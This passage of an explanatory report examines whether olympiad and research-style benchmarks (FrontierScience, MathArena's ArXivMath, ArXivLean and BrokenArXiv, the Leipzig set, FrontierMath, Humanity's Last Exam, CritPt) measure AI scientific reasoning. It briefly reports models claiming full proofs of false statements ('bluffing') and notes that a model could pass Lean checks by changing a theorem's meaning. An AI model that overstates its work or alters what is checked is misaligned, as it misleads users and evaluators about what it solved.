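Training the model to imitate worked solutions made it worse at getting answers and better at writing proofs, so these are partly separate skills. They also overlap, because the next stage rewarded only correct answers and still raised the basic proof score by 19 points. Rewarding sound proofs after that led to gains almost entirely on the advanced proofs.

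If this training had improved scientific reasoning in general, scores should also have risen on other tasks. Li and colleagues tested both models on FrontierScience, a set of expert-level science questions with an olympiad part and a research part.

| Test | Starting model, % | SU-01 without repeated checking, % |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-Bench proofs, overall | 20.0 | 57.6 |
| FrontierScience olympiad, physics | 57.5 | 62.5 |
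| FrontierScience olympiad, chemistry | 57.5 | 69.4 |
| FrontierScience olympiad, biology | 27.5 | 25.0 |
| FrontierScience research, all subjects | 3.3 | 11.7 |

Proof scores nearly tripled, while most other gains were small. The average score on the 2024 IPhO theory paper rose only from 23.1 to 23.5 out of 30. In the olympiad part of FrontierScience, chemistry scores improved most, even though neither reward stage used chemistry problems. In the research part, chemistry stayed at 10% while biology rose from 0% to 15%.

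On the research questions, SU-01 solved 7 of 60 (11.7%) and the starting model solved 2 (3.3%). Li and colleagues see SU-01's score as early evidence of transfer, but even if SU-01 solved both of the questions that the starting model solved, the improvement comes from five questions, too few to rule out chance.

Besides olympiad problems, the worked solutions used for training included general science, programming and ordinary instructions, any of which could have helped with chemistry or research. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of the starting model on olympiad problems and another on an equal amount of other material, then compare them on a much larger set of research questions.

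### Is using a known toolkit reasoning?

Sceptics argue that contest problems are easier than research problems because setters choose ones that a well-prepared school student can solve with familiar techniques. An AI developer can train a model on far more past problems than any student could work through. The model then only has to combine those techniques correctly to solve a new contest problem, whereas a research problem may need a technique that nobody has invented.

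SU-01's solutions give this argument some support. The model did well when it could translate a problem into coordinates, complex numbers or remainders. It failed on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO because it overlooked a constraint on how the pieces fitted together, and on Problem 2 of the 2026 USAMO because it left gaps in an argument about strategy.

Bradford (2026), in *What Does AI Do for Olympiad Students?*, reports hearing this dismissal and disagrees with it. Bradford, a New York high school student with a good deal of problem-solving experience, once invented a problem and solved it in about forty minutes. GPT-6 then found a much cleaner solution by a different approach in about three minutes. Bradford calls this ability "notable" and useful, but a narrow part of olympiad mathematics, and has found models poor at writing good problems.

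One can take this reply further than Bradford does. If reasoning means getting from known facts to a justified answer without being given the method, then choosing and combining known tools is reasoning. The proof for Problem 5 above needs only prime factors, remainders and induction. The training data of the eleven models of 2025 surely covered all of these, yet the models still failed. The models that now write complete proofs for new problems must therefore have gained something beyond knowledge of these tools.

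A sceptic can accept this and still say that the ability is narrow. The remaining factual question is how much the ability depends on the features of exams. Success on another new contest would not settle this, because both sides expect the model to succeed. Bradford's problem has the same limitation because it is contest-style and has a short solution. A more useful test removes one exam feature and keeps the mathematics about equally hard.

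The closest to this is a comparison Dekoninck and colleagues ran on the September edition of BrokenArXiv. They asked GPT-6.1 Sol to prove 53 of the false statements and the corresponding true ones, twice each.

| Response | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a full proof | 70 | 2 |
| Admits that the proof is incomplete | 34 | 49 |
| Says that the statement is false | 2 | 55 |

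A model that assumed every statement was true would claim proofs about equally often in both columns. Sol claimed them 35 times as often for the true statements, although nobody checked whether those 70 proofs were correct. The four responses that got the truth value wrong all concerned one question, where Sol relied on a theorem published in 1996 that the new paper had refuted. So the guarantee that a statement is true explains little of Sol's success. The same comparison for Gemini 4 Argon would show whether its low scores come from relying on that guarantee.

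Nobody has an equally clean test of how much models depend on the syllabus or on short solutions, because removing either one usually makes the problem harder too. In March 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues asked models to prove a theorem about routes through highly symmetric networks, whose published proof takes up nearly all of a 17-page paper. None of the models came close to even a convincing sketch. They may have failed because they depend on short solutions and familiar methods, or because the theorem was too hard for them.

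## Which parts of science do the exams leave out?

Scientists have already done most of the work behind a result by the time it appears in an exam question. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which describes the OpenAI benchmark of that name, gives an olympiad-style example from biology. Researchers treat human cells with CPT, a drug that blocks an enzyme called topoisomerase I. The RNA from one gene then comes out about 2,000 units long, although the gene's sequence predicts 2,300. Adding a second drug, TSA, brings most of the RNA back to 2,300 units. The candidate has to name the process that mainly controls how the cell cuts and joins this RNA. The answer is the speed of RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies the gene. CPT slows the enzyme down, and TSA loosens the packing of the DNA so that the enzyme can move faster.

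A candidate needs to know what the two drugs do and put the facts together. A biologist would first have to decide that the gene was worth studying, notice the short RNA and check that it was not a measurement error. They would then have to suspect the polymerase and think of using TSA to test that idea. After the test, they would still need to rule out other explanations, such as TSA changing the amount of the proteins that cut and join the RNA.

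| Part of the work | Exam candidate | Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Receives it from the setters | Looks for one that is both important and solvable |
| Reading the literature | Studies a syllabus beforehand | Finds the relevant papers and decides which to believe |
| Forming hypotheses | Looks for the explanation the setters had in mind | Proposes several, all of which may be wrong |
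| Designing and running experiments | Follows instructions, or reads the results on paper | Decides what to measure and repairs the set-up when it fails |
| Judging evidence | Gets data that point to one answer | Gets noisy data and studies that conflict |
| Noticing a badly posed question | Can assume the question is sound | Often has to restate the question or drop it |
| Persisting | Works for a few hours | Works for months or years, perhaps for nothing |

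Olympiad contestants have much less time to work on a problem than scientists do. Zhao and colleagues divided the three theory problems of the 2026 IPhO into 23 parts, and a contestant has about 13 minutes on average for each. Longer tests of AI systems are still short by a scientist's standards. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) sets AI agents end-to-end physics research tasks, and the average run took between one and two and a half hours, depending on the model.

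Exams also leave out a more basic part of research, which is deciding what to assume when a problem is incomplete. When Ansari and colleagues checked physics benchmarks, they counted a missing assumption as a fault in the question. They repaired 29 of the 49 questions they kept from a test of condensed matter theory, for example by adding a missing boundary condition or making a convention explicit. These repairs make the test fairer, but they remove decisions that physicists have to make for themselves in research.

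Models are also much weaker at weighing a body of literature than at answering exam questions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared models' conclusions with those of 185 recent medical reviews. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a factual precision of 0.44 and a recall of 0.45, so it stated much that the reviews did not support and missed much of what they contained. Skill at scientific reasoning also does not guarantee skill at forecasting results, according to *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026).

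### The missing laboratory

AI evaluations usually leave out the practical part of the science olympiads. The best AI score on the 2026 IPhO theory exam was 29.75 out of 30, but the whole competition is worth 50 marks, so the model earned 59.5% of the marks available to students.

A practical exam tests whether students can take careful measurements, estimate the errors in them and deal with equipment problems. A language model could do some of the analysis from a table of readings, but that would not test the steps where errors arise. Models may also be weak at analysis, since those in ScienceArena scored lower on interpreting experimental data than on biochemistry.

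Adding the practical exam would bring back only part of experimental science. The organisers choose the equipment, try out the experiment beforehand and know roughly what result to expect. The student rarely has to decide whether the experiment is worth doing.

### Mathematics

A written exam covers more of mathematics than of an experimental science, because mathematics has no laboratory. A contestant writes proofs, as a research mathematician does, and readers can check both by following the argument. In physics, a correct derivation shows only what follows from the assumptions, and someone still has to find out whether those assumptions hold in nature. Mathematicians do run a kind of experiment when they compute many cases to look for a pattern or a counterexample, but a model can do that entirely on a computer.

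Mathematics exams still leave out choosing a problem, inventing new definitions and judging whether a result is worth having. Whoever set the USAMO problem about sums of powers of $\binom{n}{i}$ had to notice that the expression was interesting and that the answer would be neat. Bradford, a student, found models poor at this part of the work. The exams also leave out false conjectures, which BrokenArXiv tests, and problems that take years, as Riehl says research problems can. Even so, a near-perfect score on a proof contest covers more of the work in its field than one on a chemistry theory paper, but neither covers all of it.

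### FrontierScience

FrontierScience is the most direct attempt to compare olympiad questions with research questions, because OpenAI commissioned both kinds for the same benchmark. The public version has 100 olympiad-style and 60 research-style questions.

The Olympiad questions came from 42 former international medallists or national team coaches, who had won 108 medals between them. Each has a short answer, which is a number or formula in physics and chemistry and usually a phrase in biology. The Research questions came from 45 scientists, all doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers or professors. Each Research question was meant to represent a subproblem that a researcher might meet during a project, and to take at least three to five hours.

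The writers tested their drafts on OpenAI's own models. They had to change any Olympiad question that a model answered correctly, and they discarded or substantially changed any Research question on which a model scored highly. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the benchmark to be biased against OpenAI's models compared with other companies' models. At least one other expert then reviewed each Olympiad question, and at least two reviewed each Research question. OpenAI collected more than 700 questions and published the 160 that survived a final review. It kept the rest private so that it could later check whether models had seen the public ones.

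A Research answer is scored out of 10 under a rubric and needs at least 7 points to pass. GPT-5 marks both sets. For Research answers, it is instructed to follow the rubric even where it judges the rubric to be wrong.

One Olympiad question in physics places two masses, $M_1$ and $M_2$, a distance $R$ apart in a frame that rotates with them. It asks where on the negative side of the axis a third, very small mass could stay at rest, to first order in $\alpha = M_2/(M_1 + M_2)$. In units where $R$, the rotation rate and the combined pull of the masses are all 1, $M_1$ lies at $-\alpha$ and $M_2$ at $1 - \alpha$. At a distance $r$ from the centre, gravity balances the outward force when

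$$\frac{1-\alpha}{(r-\alpha)^2} + \frac{\alpha}{(r+1-\alpha)^2} = r$$

Writing $r = 1 + \delta$ and keeping only first-order terms gives $1 + \alpha - 2\delta + \alpha/4 = 1 + \delta$, so $\delta = 5\alpha/12$. The answer is $-R(1 + 5\alpha/12)$. OpenAI required new questions, but this is the third Lagrange point, whose position is a textbook result, so a model could recall the answer without deriving it.

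OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) includes a Research question about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules used as dyes. Answering it requires explaining how changing the nitrogen atoms that link the parts of the ring affects the nickel compound's electronic structure, spectra and reactivity, and how chemists make those changes.

The rubric gives one point for describing a method based on thiolates, a class of sulphur compounds, and explaining how the size of the positive ions in the mixture affects the outcome. Other points depend on what happens when the ring has 16 or 17 electrons of a certain type instead of the usual 18. The question mentions neither thiolates nor these numbers. The sample answer gives a fluent general account of the topic but earns nothing for the thiolate method. A good chemist who had not read about this work would probably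 miss that point too.

### What the 52-point gap measures

When FrontierScience launched in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad set and 25% on the Research set. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the Olympiad set, and the older GPT-5 matched GPT-5.2's 25% on the Research set. The models could not browse the web. Many readers took the gap between the two sets as a measure of how far exam skill falls short of research, as in The Decoder's headline, *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*.

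The gap is too large to be due to chance. Treating each set as a random sample of questions gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 38 to 66 points. But the two sets differ in several ways besides how open the questions are.

One difference is the pass mark. A model that averages 6 points on every Research question can score anything from 0% upwards, depending on how often it reaches 7. As a rough model, suppose that each question has ten one-point criteria and that an answer meets each of them independently with probability $q$. The chance of a pass is then

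$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=7}^{10}\binom{10}{k}q^k(1-q)^{10-k}$$

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system that can divide a task among several AI agents, gives both average points and pass rates, so the formula can be checked against its results. The system averaged 6.7 points with one agent and 6.9 with a team. From those averages, the formula predicts pass rates of 57% and 62%. The actual rates were 55.0% and 63.3%.

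By the same formula, GPT-5.2's pass rate of 25% corresponds to an average of about 5.4 points. Real criteria are not independent, so its true average could be quite different. But if it was near 5.4, GPT-5.2 earned more than half of the marks even though it failed three-quarters of the time. Partial credit would raise its Olympiad score too, so subtracting 54 from 77 does not give a corrected gap.

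Olympiad and research questions also differ in the specialist knowledge they require, and two experiments help to separate this from reasoning. Wang and colleagues varied GPT-5.2's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much it thinks before answering. More effort raised its score from 67.5% to 77.1% on the Olympiad set and from 18% to 25% on the Research set. On the Rasch scale, which adjusts for the different starting points, these gains are almost equal, at 0.48 and 0.42 units. OpenAI's older o3 did slightly worse on the Research set at high effort than at medium, so more effort does not always help.

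More searching, by contrast, helped much more on the Research set than on the Olympiad set. *Argus* (2026) describes a web-search system built on a small open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With one searcher, it scored 72.0% on the Olympiad set and 5.4% on the Research set. With eight searchers and a coordinator that checked the evidence and requested more, it scored 80.0% and 25.0%. The gain was 0.44 Rasch units on the Olympiad set and 1.76 on the Research set. The extra checking may also have helped, and the searches could have turned up material from the public questions. Still, the most likely reason for the uneven gain is that Research questions depend much more on facts a model can look up.

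The filtering also affects the gap. If writers had rejected more of the Olympiad questions that were easy for OpenAI's models, GPT-5.2 would have scored below 77% and the gap would have been smaller. The mix of subjects differs too, since the Research set has 20 questions in each science and the Olympiad set has fewer in biology, the subject in which models did worst there.

Grading is less certain on the Research set, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They report that model and human marks did not differ meaningfully, but low scores on research-style questions have been misleading elsewhere. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score was 32.3% on CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions. When Ansari and colleagues regraded 56 of the 70 questions against their own reference answers, the model scored 82.6%, before they had reworded any questions. Nobody has done a similar audit of FrontierScience.

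Neither set has a human score, either. A professor of plasma physics might do badly on the phthalocyanine question, and a synthetic chemist would probably do worse on the Research question about plasma waves, where most of the points are for specific equations. So 25% could be below, equal to or above what a typical scientist would get across all 60 questions.

The gap reflects longer tasks, a demanding pass mark, uncertain grading and specialist knowledge, as well as whatever models lose when a question is more open, so it cannot be used to measure exam technique. The Research questions are not very open either, because each one states the problem and its rubric specifies what a good answer must contain. OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark does not test whether models can come up with new hypotheses or work with real experiments. A better test of openness would use two questions about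 the same piece of research, one that provides all the necessary data and asks for a short answer, and one that leaves the model to decide what it needs.

### Has the gap narrowed?

Developers have since reported much higher Research scores. The table combines scores from *Argus*, published in May 2026, and *Apodex 1.1*, published in August. Both include results taken from other developers.

| System | Olympiad, % | Research, % | Source |
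|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 25.2 | *Argus* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.7 | 20.0 | *Argus* |
| Seed2.0 Pro | 74.0 | 33.4 | *Argus* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 23.3 | *Argus* |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 68.0 | 3.3 | *Argus* |
| Argus, eight searchers | 80.0 | 25.0 | *Argus* |
| GPT-5.5 | | 33.9 | *Apodex 1.1* |
| Muse Spark | | 38.0 | *Apodex 1.1* |
| Seed2.1 Deep Think | | 40.7 | *Apodex 1.1* |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (0731 version) | | 55.0 | *Apodex 1.1* |
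| Apodex 1.1, one agent | | 55.0 | *Apodex 1.1* |
| Apodex 1.1, team of agents | | 63.3 | *Apodex 1.1* |

The best Research score rose from 25% to 63% in eight months. Even if the Apodex team of agents got full marks on the Olympiad set, the gap between its Olympiad and Research scores would be 37 points, compared with 52 for GPT-5.2. If it scored about 80%, as Argus did, the gap would be about 17 points.

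Part of this rise comes from the pass mark. Under the rough model above, going from 25% to 63% takes only about one and a half more points per question. Adding a team of agents raised Apodex's average by 0.2 points and its pass rate by more than eight percentage points, or five questions out of 60. Apodex could also use tools, while GPT-5.2 had to answer without browsing. By August, the 60 questions had been public for eight months. OpenAI could show how much this exposure matters by running the newer systems on its private questions.

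Differences in set-up also make the table unreliable for close comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 20.0% on Research in *Argus*, where it could search the web, but 16.7% in *Apodex 1.1*, a difference of two questions.

High Research scores do not always go with high olympiad scores. Working as a single agent, Apodex 1.1 earned only 16 of 42 points on the 2026 USAMO, where GPT-5.5 earned about 41, yet it scored 21 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on Research. ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro passed only a third of the Research questions, although it earned 35 points and a gold medal on the 2025 IMO problems, according to the *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026). These cases compare mathematical proofs with questions in other sciences, and some systems had more help from tools than others, but they suggest that the Research set differs from an olympiad in more than difficulty.

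A good Research score is also weak evidence of how well a model works with messy data. The Apodex team of agents solved six of 17 biology tasks that used realistic, noisy datasets and that people find difficult. Claude Opus 5 scored 49.4% on a test of this kind. ByteDance reported competitive results on the Research set for its Seed2.1 models, but conceded in Doubao's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026) that the models still had room to improve on the hardest open-ended tasks and research problems.

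Scores on the Olympiad set have risen much less. GPT-5.2 scored 77.1% in December 2025, and the best score in *Argus* five months later was 80.0%, about three more questions correct. Leading models from five developers scored between 73% and 77%. None of these systems belongs to the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families, so scores may have started to rise again since.

Wrong answer keys could explain the plateau, and removing questions that models answer correctly raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose that 3% of draft questions have a wrong key and that a model solves 80% of the sound ones. If the writers discard every question the model answers correctly, about 13% of the remaining questions have wrong keys, and a perfect model would score about 87%. FrontierScience's reviewers should have caught many of these errors, so the real share may be far smaller. Its remaining questions could also just be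 hard, since the writers changed the ones that OpenAI's models could solve.

Comparing the models' individual answers could help distinguish between these explanations. If strong models from different developers give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. If they give many different answers, or if the newest models solve questions that older ones missed, the questions are probably sound but difficult.

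## Do fresh research questions with known answers solve the problem?

Some tests replace olympiad problems with research questions that also have checkable answers. No school syllabus covers these questions, and few models can have trained on one taken from a paper posted last month. Most of these tests are in mathematics, where a research result can often be stated as a number or a formula.

### How MathArena turns papers into questions

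MathArena started by running models on new student contests. Once the best models had near-perfect scores, Dekoninck and colleagues dropped the contests and rebuilt the project around arXiv, a website where mathematicians post new papers. MathArena now has three active tests. ArXivMath requires final answers, ArXivLean requires formal proofs, and BrokenArXiv is the collection of false statements.

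For the early editions of ArXivMath, which began in December 2025, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote about 200 questions a month from the abstracts of new papers. Automated checks removed questions that a solver could not answer without the paper or could guess from earlier work. The checks also removed papers that disclosed any use of AI. About 30 questions a month remained after human review.

Models improved so quickly that the group changed its method in August 2026. The new method favours questions that mathematicians had already asked in print before the paper answered them. Of the 57 questions in the August edition, 25 came from papers that resolved an open problem, and the rest still required a substantial new result. Building an edition takes four steps:

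1. GPT-6 Astra reads the abstracts of recent papers and rejects about 95% of them.
2. For each remaining paper, it reads the full text and writes one question, with the answer and the passages that support it. The question must include every definition and assumption that a solver needs.
3. It then checks that the passages support the answer, that the answer is new and unique, and that the question does not give it away.
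4. A person reviews each question and corrects or rejects it.

Producing an edition takes about $100 in model use and a day of a reviewer's time. Running the models on the problems can cost more, since Gemini 4 Argon averaged $11.49 per problem across the active tests. The group publishes an edition every month and retires it after three months, but it skipped July 2026 for lack of money.

One August question is about harmonic functions, which can describe steady temperatures. If a smooth harmonic function on a solid ball of radius 1 is not zero everywhere, the function and its rate of change in every direction may still both be zero on part of the ball's surface. The question is how large the area of that part can be. The answer must lie between 0 and $4\pi$, the area of the whole surface, and those two values are the obvious guesses.

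A correct guess earns full marks. GPT-6 Astra presented all 13 of its wrong answers as guesses, which would have warned a user not to rely on them. But the score doesn't show how many of its correct answers were guesses too.

The August update also let the models, which had previously worked without tools, run calculations in Python and SageMath, a mathematics program. They still have no internet access. An LLM judge marks the answers. When the group tested this judge on earlier editions, its marks were correct for 99.65% of the responses.

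### Checking proofs by computer

ArXivLean removes the reward for guessing by requiring a proof in Lean, the language that AxiomProver used for the Putnam. In Lean, both the theorem and the proof are code. This is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
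```

The top line states the theorem. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself, so the next two lines rewrite the assumptions as $a = r + r$ and $b = s + s$. The last line supplies $r + s$ as the number that gives $a + b$ when added to itself, and `omega`, a built-in arithmetic procedure, proves that it does. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the last line had supplied $r + s + 1$ instead, Lean would have rejected the proof.

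Graders therefore need no rubric or LLM judge, however long the proof. A model could still pass by changing the meaning of the theorem, so MathArena uses a tool called Comparator to check for this.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. If the person or model translating the claim leaves out an assumption, the statement might be false or much easier to prove. A MathArena author with Lean experience therefore compares each statement with its source. This takes so much work that ArXivLean has a new edition only every three months. One item from June is to prove that, in twelve dimensions, 840 equal balls can be arranged in infinitely many different ways around a central ball of the same size so that all of them touch it and none overlap.

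The reviewer also keeps only statements whose proofs someone could reasonably write in Lean. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models score close to zero without this filter. ArXivLean scores therefore apply to a selected part of research mathematics.

*LemmaBench* (2026) covers more of mathematics by asking models to write ordinary-language proofs of lemmas, the smaller results used to prove a theorem. A week of new papers provides hundreds of lemmas, while a month provides only tens of questions with checkable answers. But a judge has to inspect every proof, which brings back the grading problems that Lean avoids.

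### How quickly the scores rose

Dekoninck and colleagues report these scores for five leading models:

| Model | ArXivMath, August, % | ArXivMath, September, % | ArXivMath, October, % | ArXivLean, September, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.5 | 91.5 | 90.4 | 35.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.0 | 82.1 | 79.8 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.0 | 39.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.9 | 64.2 | 45.7 | 17.0 |
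| DeepSeek V4.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 38.3 | |

GPT-6.1 Sol's August score is equivalent to 55 correct answers out of 57, on an edition that the group had just made harder. The model must have correctly answered at least 23 of the 25 questions from papers that resolved an open problem. ArXivMath is therefore already nearly saturated for the best model, although it still separates that model from its rivals.

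Across all the active tests, the best model's score rose from a little under 20% to 80.6% in a year. The starting score, GPT-5's, is partly a statistical estimate because the group doesn't run old models on every new question. The group checked such estimates against results it had set aside and found an average error of 5.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the rise.

Not all of the increase comes from better mathematics. Of the 373 active questions, 163 belong to BrokenArXiv, where a model can score 66.7% by giving up every time. A model that stopped bluffing would raise its average without solving any more problems.

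ArXivLean has the most room for improvement, but its scores depend on programming as well as mathematics. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25 problems there and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 19, and Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that Opus's stronger coding may be the reason. The difference could also be chance. It would be significant on the standard test for paired results only if Opus had solved every problem that Sol solved.

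Since an OpenAI model writes the ArXivMath questions, they might favor other OpenAI models. To check, the group had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each write 65 questions from the September papers. Four models ranked in the same order on all three sets. Gemini showed no advantage on its own questions, scoring 51.5% on them and 76.2% on Sol's. Nobody reviewed these questions, but Sol's answers matched about nine in ten of the reference answers in every set. Few reference answers can therefore be wrong, unless Sol made the same mistakes as the models that wrote the questions.

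### A hundred questions from Leipzig

For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026), 49 mathematicians wrote 100 questions in April and May 2026, mostly during a three-day workshop. Each question needed a unique answer that was hard to guess, and its difficulty could not come from computation alone. Contributors could not use unpublished results, and they could submit a question only if at most three of five current models answered it correctly.

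One question is how many ways the numbers 1 to 20 can be arranged so that exactly 30 pairs are out of order and no four entries, read from left to right, have the same relative order as 1324 or 2314.

The organisers then tested models in four stages:

| Stage (2026) | Model configurations | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Unsolved by any model so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 13 | 10 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
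| May 22 | 3 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| June 2 | 2, with long thinking time | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| September 28 | 9 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

The drop from 41 unsolved questions to 16 came mainly from repeated attempts. GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions at least once in 20 attempts, but only 52% of its attempts were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 questions at least once, but it answered 19 of them correctly in only three or fewer attempts. Some of these rare successes may have been guesses, because Stump and colleagues found that several questions had very few possible answers. A model with a 5% chance of guessing the answer on each attempt has a 64% chance of getting it right at least once in 20 attempts.

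The next drop, from 16 to 2, is better evidence of ability. GPT-5.5 Pro, which thinks for longer and could search the web and run code, was right in 79% of its attempts and solved 69 questions all three times. By September, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro had each solved 91 questions in a single attempt.

Tools made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 questions when it could run code but 68 when it could only search the web. The search-only run did worse partly because the model used up its budget on repeated searches, and the run with code also had a higher effort setting. Tool use also mattered in MathArena's tests on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, where raising the limit on tool calls from 20 to 200 doubled DeepSeek-v3.2's score to 50%.

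Models also helped to find mistakes in the Leipzig questions. An AI review flagged 16 possible problems, after which the contributors revised 12 questions and the organisers removed three. The contributors later corrected four more answers, three of them to match GPT-5.5 Pro's. Stump and colleagues conclude that testing the best models with exercises based on published research has "reached its limits", but that such exercises can still measure other models.

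### FrontierMath

Epoch AI did more to keep its questions secret. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, mathematicians wrote 338 original problems for FrontierMath, and only 12 are public. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and the 43 in Tier 4 are at research level. Models can run Python and must submit their answers as code. They get no partial credit (Our World in Data, 2026).

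In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro set a record of 38% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. That spring, FrontierMath's makers expected the benchmark to last another year or two, Skuse reported. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%, equivalent to 40 of the 41 private problems, and declared the test saturated. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%.

Some of the rise came from corrections to the test. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human checks, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the set. On Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If the errors in those 19 problems had made it impossible to earn credit, even a perfect model would have scored about 62% on the original Tier 4.

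The errors also change the meaning of an earlier finding. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* argued that more attempts would not get the models of the time past 70%. As a check, GPT-5 made 100 more attempts at each of ten problems it had not solved, and failed every time. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, even much stronger models would be expected to level off just below 70%.

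Critics also worry about OpenAI's access to FrontierMath, which the company paid for. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* explains that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and that Epoch AI held back the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not, the opposite of what leaked answers would produce. On Tiers 1 to 3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. Epoch AI's results include no such comparison for GPT-6 Astra, but it solved 40 of 41 problems, so it must have solved nearly all of those OpenAI had not seen.

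Very low scores on other research tests reflect how their makers chose the questions more than how models perform on research mathematics in general. In April 2026, *Riemann-Bench* (2026) reported that every leading model scored below 10% on its 25 problems, even with code and web search, and concluded that research-level mathematics remained beyond them. But GPT-5.5, released that same month, solved 44 of the Leipzig questions in one attempt without either tool.

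### Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt

Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) explains that the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the data company Scale AI created it because models already scored over 90% on older tests of academic knowledge. Its 2,500 questions are multiple-choice or short-answer, and some include images. An LLM judge compares each response with the answer key. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, cite one question that asks how many paired tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird and another that requires translating ancient Palmyrene script from a tombstone.

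These questions are well outside a school syllabus, but many depend on knowing an obscure fact. A zoologist who could not answer the hummingbird question might still be very good at designing experiments. A model that answers it may have reasoned from anatomy or just found the right source.

At launch, the best score was 8.3%, from OpenAI's o1. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 48.4% by February 2026, and that human experts score around 90% in their own fields. Progress then slowed. Claude Mythos Preview led LLM Stats' May ranking, *Humanity's Last Exam*, with 64.7%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% with tools in a comparison OpenAI published in September.

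Wrong answer keys may be part of the reason. In 2025, Skarlinski and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research laboratory, estimated that published research contradicts the official answers to nearly 30% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Ansari and colleagues corrected some of the physics questions, but nobody has checked all 2,500 as thoroughly, so it is unclear how far above 65% a perfect model would score.

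Even so, Humanity's Last Exam still separates the leading models, and with 2,500 questions, the standard error of a score is only about one percentage point. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2%, well behind Claude Fable 5.1, but beat it on FrontierMath Tier 4. The two tests evidently measure different things, and breadth of knowledge probably matters more on Humanity's Last Exam.

CritPt, the physics test, has 70 questions that physicists based on their own research. GPT-5.6 Sol's published score makes the test look far from saturated, but the model did much better when Ansari and colleagues regraded 56 of the questions. Even if it failed the other 14, it would score about 66% overall, twice the published figure. The regraded score depends on Ansari and colleagues having the right answers, but the published one is too doubtful to show a large gap between olympiad physics and research physics.

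### What a known answer still gives away

Drawing questions from new papers avoids leaked problems only for a while. The Leipzig questions have been public since June 2026, though without their answers, and every model in the September stage was released after that. Many of the papers the questions come from have also appeared or soon will. Stump and colleagues expect future models to score higher for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, and think this may already have happened in September. MathArena's three-month limit protects better against this but requires constant work.

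Developers can still train models on the same kind of question after the questions are replaced. Dekoninck and colleagues applied their method to older papers and produced almost 6,000 research questions with answers. Training a very small model on a stronger model's solutions to these questions raised its ArXivMath score by 2.8 percentage points. The gain is modest, but it came from one inexpensive experiment, and a large developer could do much more. Models could then score higher on ArXivMath through a new kind of exam technique, adapted to questions that a language model extracts from papers.

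Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics papers acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. If models helped to find a result, a question about it may suit models particularly well. Dekoninck and colleagues concede that their sources may include such papers, but doubt that this affects the results much, because scores on ArXivMath have a correlation of 0.95 across 28 models with scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose questions come from human experts. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost any two mathematics tests would rank new models above old ones.

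Research questions are also not limited to the school syllabus, but the need for a short answer still restricts the subject matter. Of the 100 Leipzig questions, 36 involve algebraic geometry and 22 algebraic combinatorics, while only three involve analysis and one probability. The contributors' specialities explain some of this imbalance, but much of analysis is proving that something exists or stays within a bound, which is hard to reduce to a number that nobody could guess.

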